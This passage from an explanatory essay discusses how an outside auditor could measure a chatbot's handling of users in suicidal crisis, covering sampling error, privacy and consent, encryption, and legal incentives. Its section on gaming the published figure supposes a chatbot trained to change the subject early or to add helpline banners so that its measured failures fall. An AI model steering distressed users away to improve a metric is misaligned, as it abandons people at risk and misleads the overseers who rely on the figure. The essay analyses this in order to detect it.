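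The failure rate would remain less certain than the number of crises. The flagged sample would contain more than 1,300 confirmed crises, enough to measure how the chatbot responds to the cases its company detects. But the company misses a fifth of all crises, and the audit would have only about eight of those to grade. If the chatbot responded badly in 5% of detected crises and in four of the eight missed ones, its overall failure rate would be about 14%, with a plausible range of 7% to 21%. Narrowing that range would take several quarters of data.

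An auditor could use test accounts to check what the sample can't cover, such as alerts to parents. The auditor could record when each link became active and wait a day before testing, to avoid another dispute over timing like the one between OpenAI and Common Sense Media. If the auditor disclosed suicidal thoughts from 59 accounts and every disclosure produced a prompt alert, that would show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such disclosures do. After even one failure, the auditor would need to test more accounts.

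### Privacy and consent

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and an audit would let strangers read some of those conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz write that the industry has not agreed on how to protect users' privacy while reporting on evaluations.

The core audit would read 43,000 of the roughly 17 billion user-days in the four chosen weeks, or about one in 390,000. The auditor deliberately reads more of the flagged user-days, each of which would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being read. The readers could work in a secure room at the company, on text with names and places removed, and take away only their labels. Someone who describes an unusual job and a recent divorce may still be recognisable.

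Judging by what Cox and the Pulitzer Center report, people inside the company or working for it already read such chats. An audit would expose the chats to some more people, but the public would learn something from it. Companies should tell users plainly that people read these chats, because finding out from a leak would probably make users more reluctant to confide in a chatbot.

Clinicians also have obligations that ordinary reviewers may not. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians take on a duty of care, with legal rules on when they must act. But a clinician who reads a month-old suicide plan can't know whether the person who wrote it is safe. The audit needs a rule for such cases before it starts, and users should know the rule. For example, clinicians could alert the company's own safety team to any case with a continuing threat.

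Asking each user for permission would respect their wishes better, but it could badly bias the estimate. If 30% of users agreed but only 15% of those in crisis did, the audit would find a crisis share of 0.05% when the true share was 0.10%. A workable compromise is for auditors to read only the chats of users who consent but run the classifier on everyone's. If the classifier flags users who refused at twice the rate of those who consented, the auditors can adjust the estimate upwards. This adjustment assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for both groups, which may not be true.

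Encryption could prevent auditors from finding crises that automated systems miss. In a post opposing the *New York Times'* demand for users' conversations in a copyright lawsuit, OpenAI described plans to encrypt messages so that not even the company can read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers. An auditor could then still check some flagged chats but not the unflagged ones, where any missed crises would be. The audit would have to rely on volunteers who agreed to share their chats, which would bias the results. It would be sensible to recruit these volunteers before encryption is introduced, so that the auditor can compare results from their chats with results from all chats.

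### The incentive not to look

A company that counts its chatbot's failures creates evidence that could be used against it. If OpenAI found 500 conversations in a month in which ChatGPT had encouraged suicide, the families' lawyers would want the list, and so would the states that subpoenaed the company. If it never looked, it would have no list to hand over. SB 243 increases the risk because it lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Saltz and Leibowicz found that legal sensitivity already limits what AI companies share with one another. At their workshop in March 2026, more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and elsewhere met at OpenAI's New York offices under rules that barred them from revealing who had said what.

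Making the audit compulsory would remove most of the advantage companies get from not knowing, because they would all have the same evidence and skipping the audit would break the law. Legislators could also protect the audit's findings, but not the underlying conversations, from use in lawsuits. A 2005 US law does something similar for hospitals by keeping the safety analyses they send to approved organisations confidential, while patients can still obtain their own medical records and sue over what happened to them.

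Under this protection, a family might lose access to proof that a company knew about a problem. Making the protection conditional would be fairer. A company that found a grave failure would keep the protection if it fixed the failure within a month and lose it if it did nothing.

### Gaming the published figure

Once a number affects a company's reputation, the company will try to improve it, and the easiest ways may not help anyone. The company could lower its measured failure rate by adding a helpline banner to every reply, defining crisis more narrowly, or training the chatbot to change the subject so early that users never say what is wrong.

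A company has less opportunity to manipulate the results if the auditor samples conversations after they have taken place. It can prepare its chatbot for published test questions, but it can't improve conversations that have already ended, and it doesn't know which ones the auditor will choose. Fixed definitions also stop it from lowering its reported figures by narrowing what counts as a crisis.

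Changing the subject is harder to detect, because when a person gives up and closes the app, there is no failure to count. Comparing several published figures would reveal it. If bad responses and the share of users showing a crisis both fell by half, but surveys found no matching fall in the population, the chatbot had probably become worse at letting people talk. The auditor could also ask a few hundred consenting users each quarter whether they had been suicidal and whether they had told the chatbot. This would be the first direct measurement of the disclosure share, and a company would find it hard to raise that share without making its chatbot easier to confide in.

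Nobody has yet shown that publishing such figures makes anyone safer. McBain and colleagues say they did not test whether monitoring by tiers would improve people's health. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Washington's chatbot law, told Mills Rodrigo that he welcomed the state's fast action but wanted more data from the big model companies so that lawmakers could make better-informed decisions.
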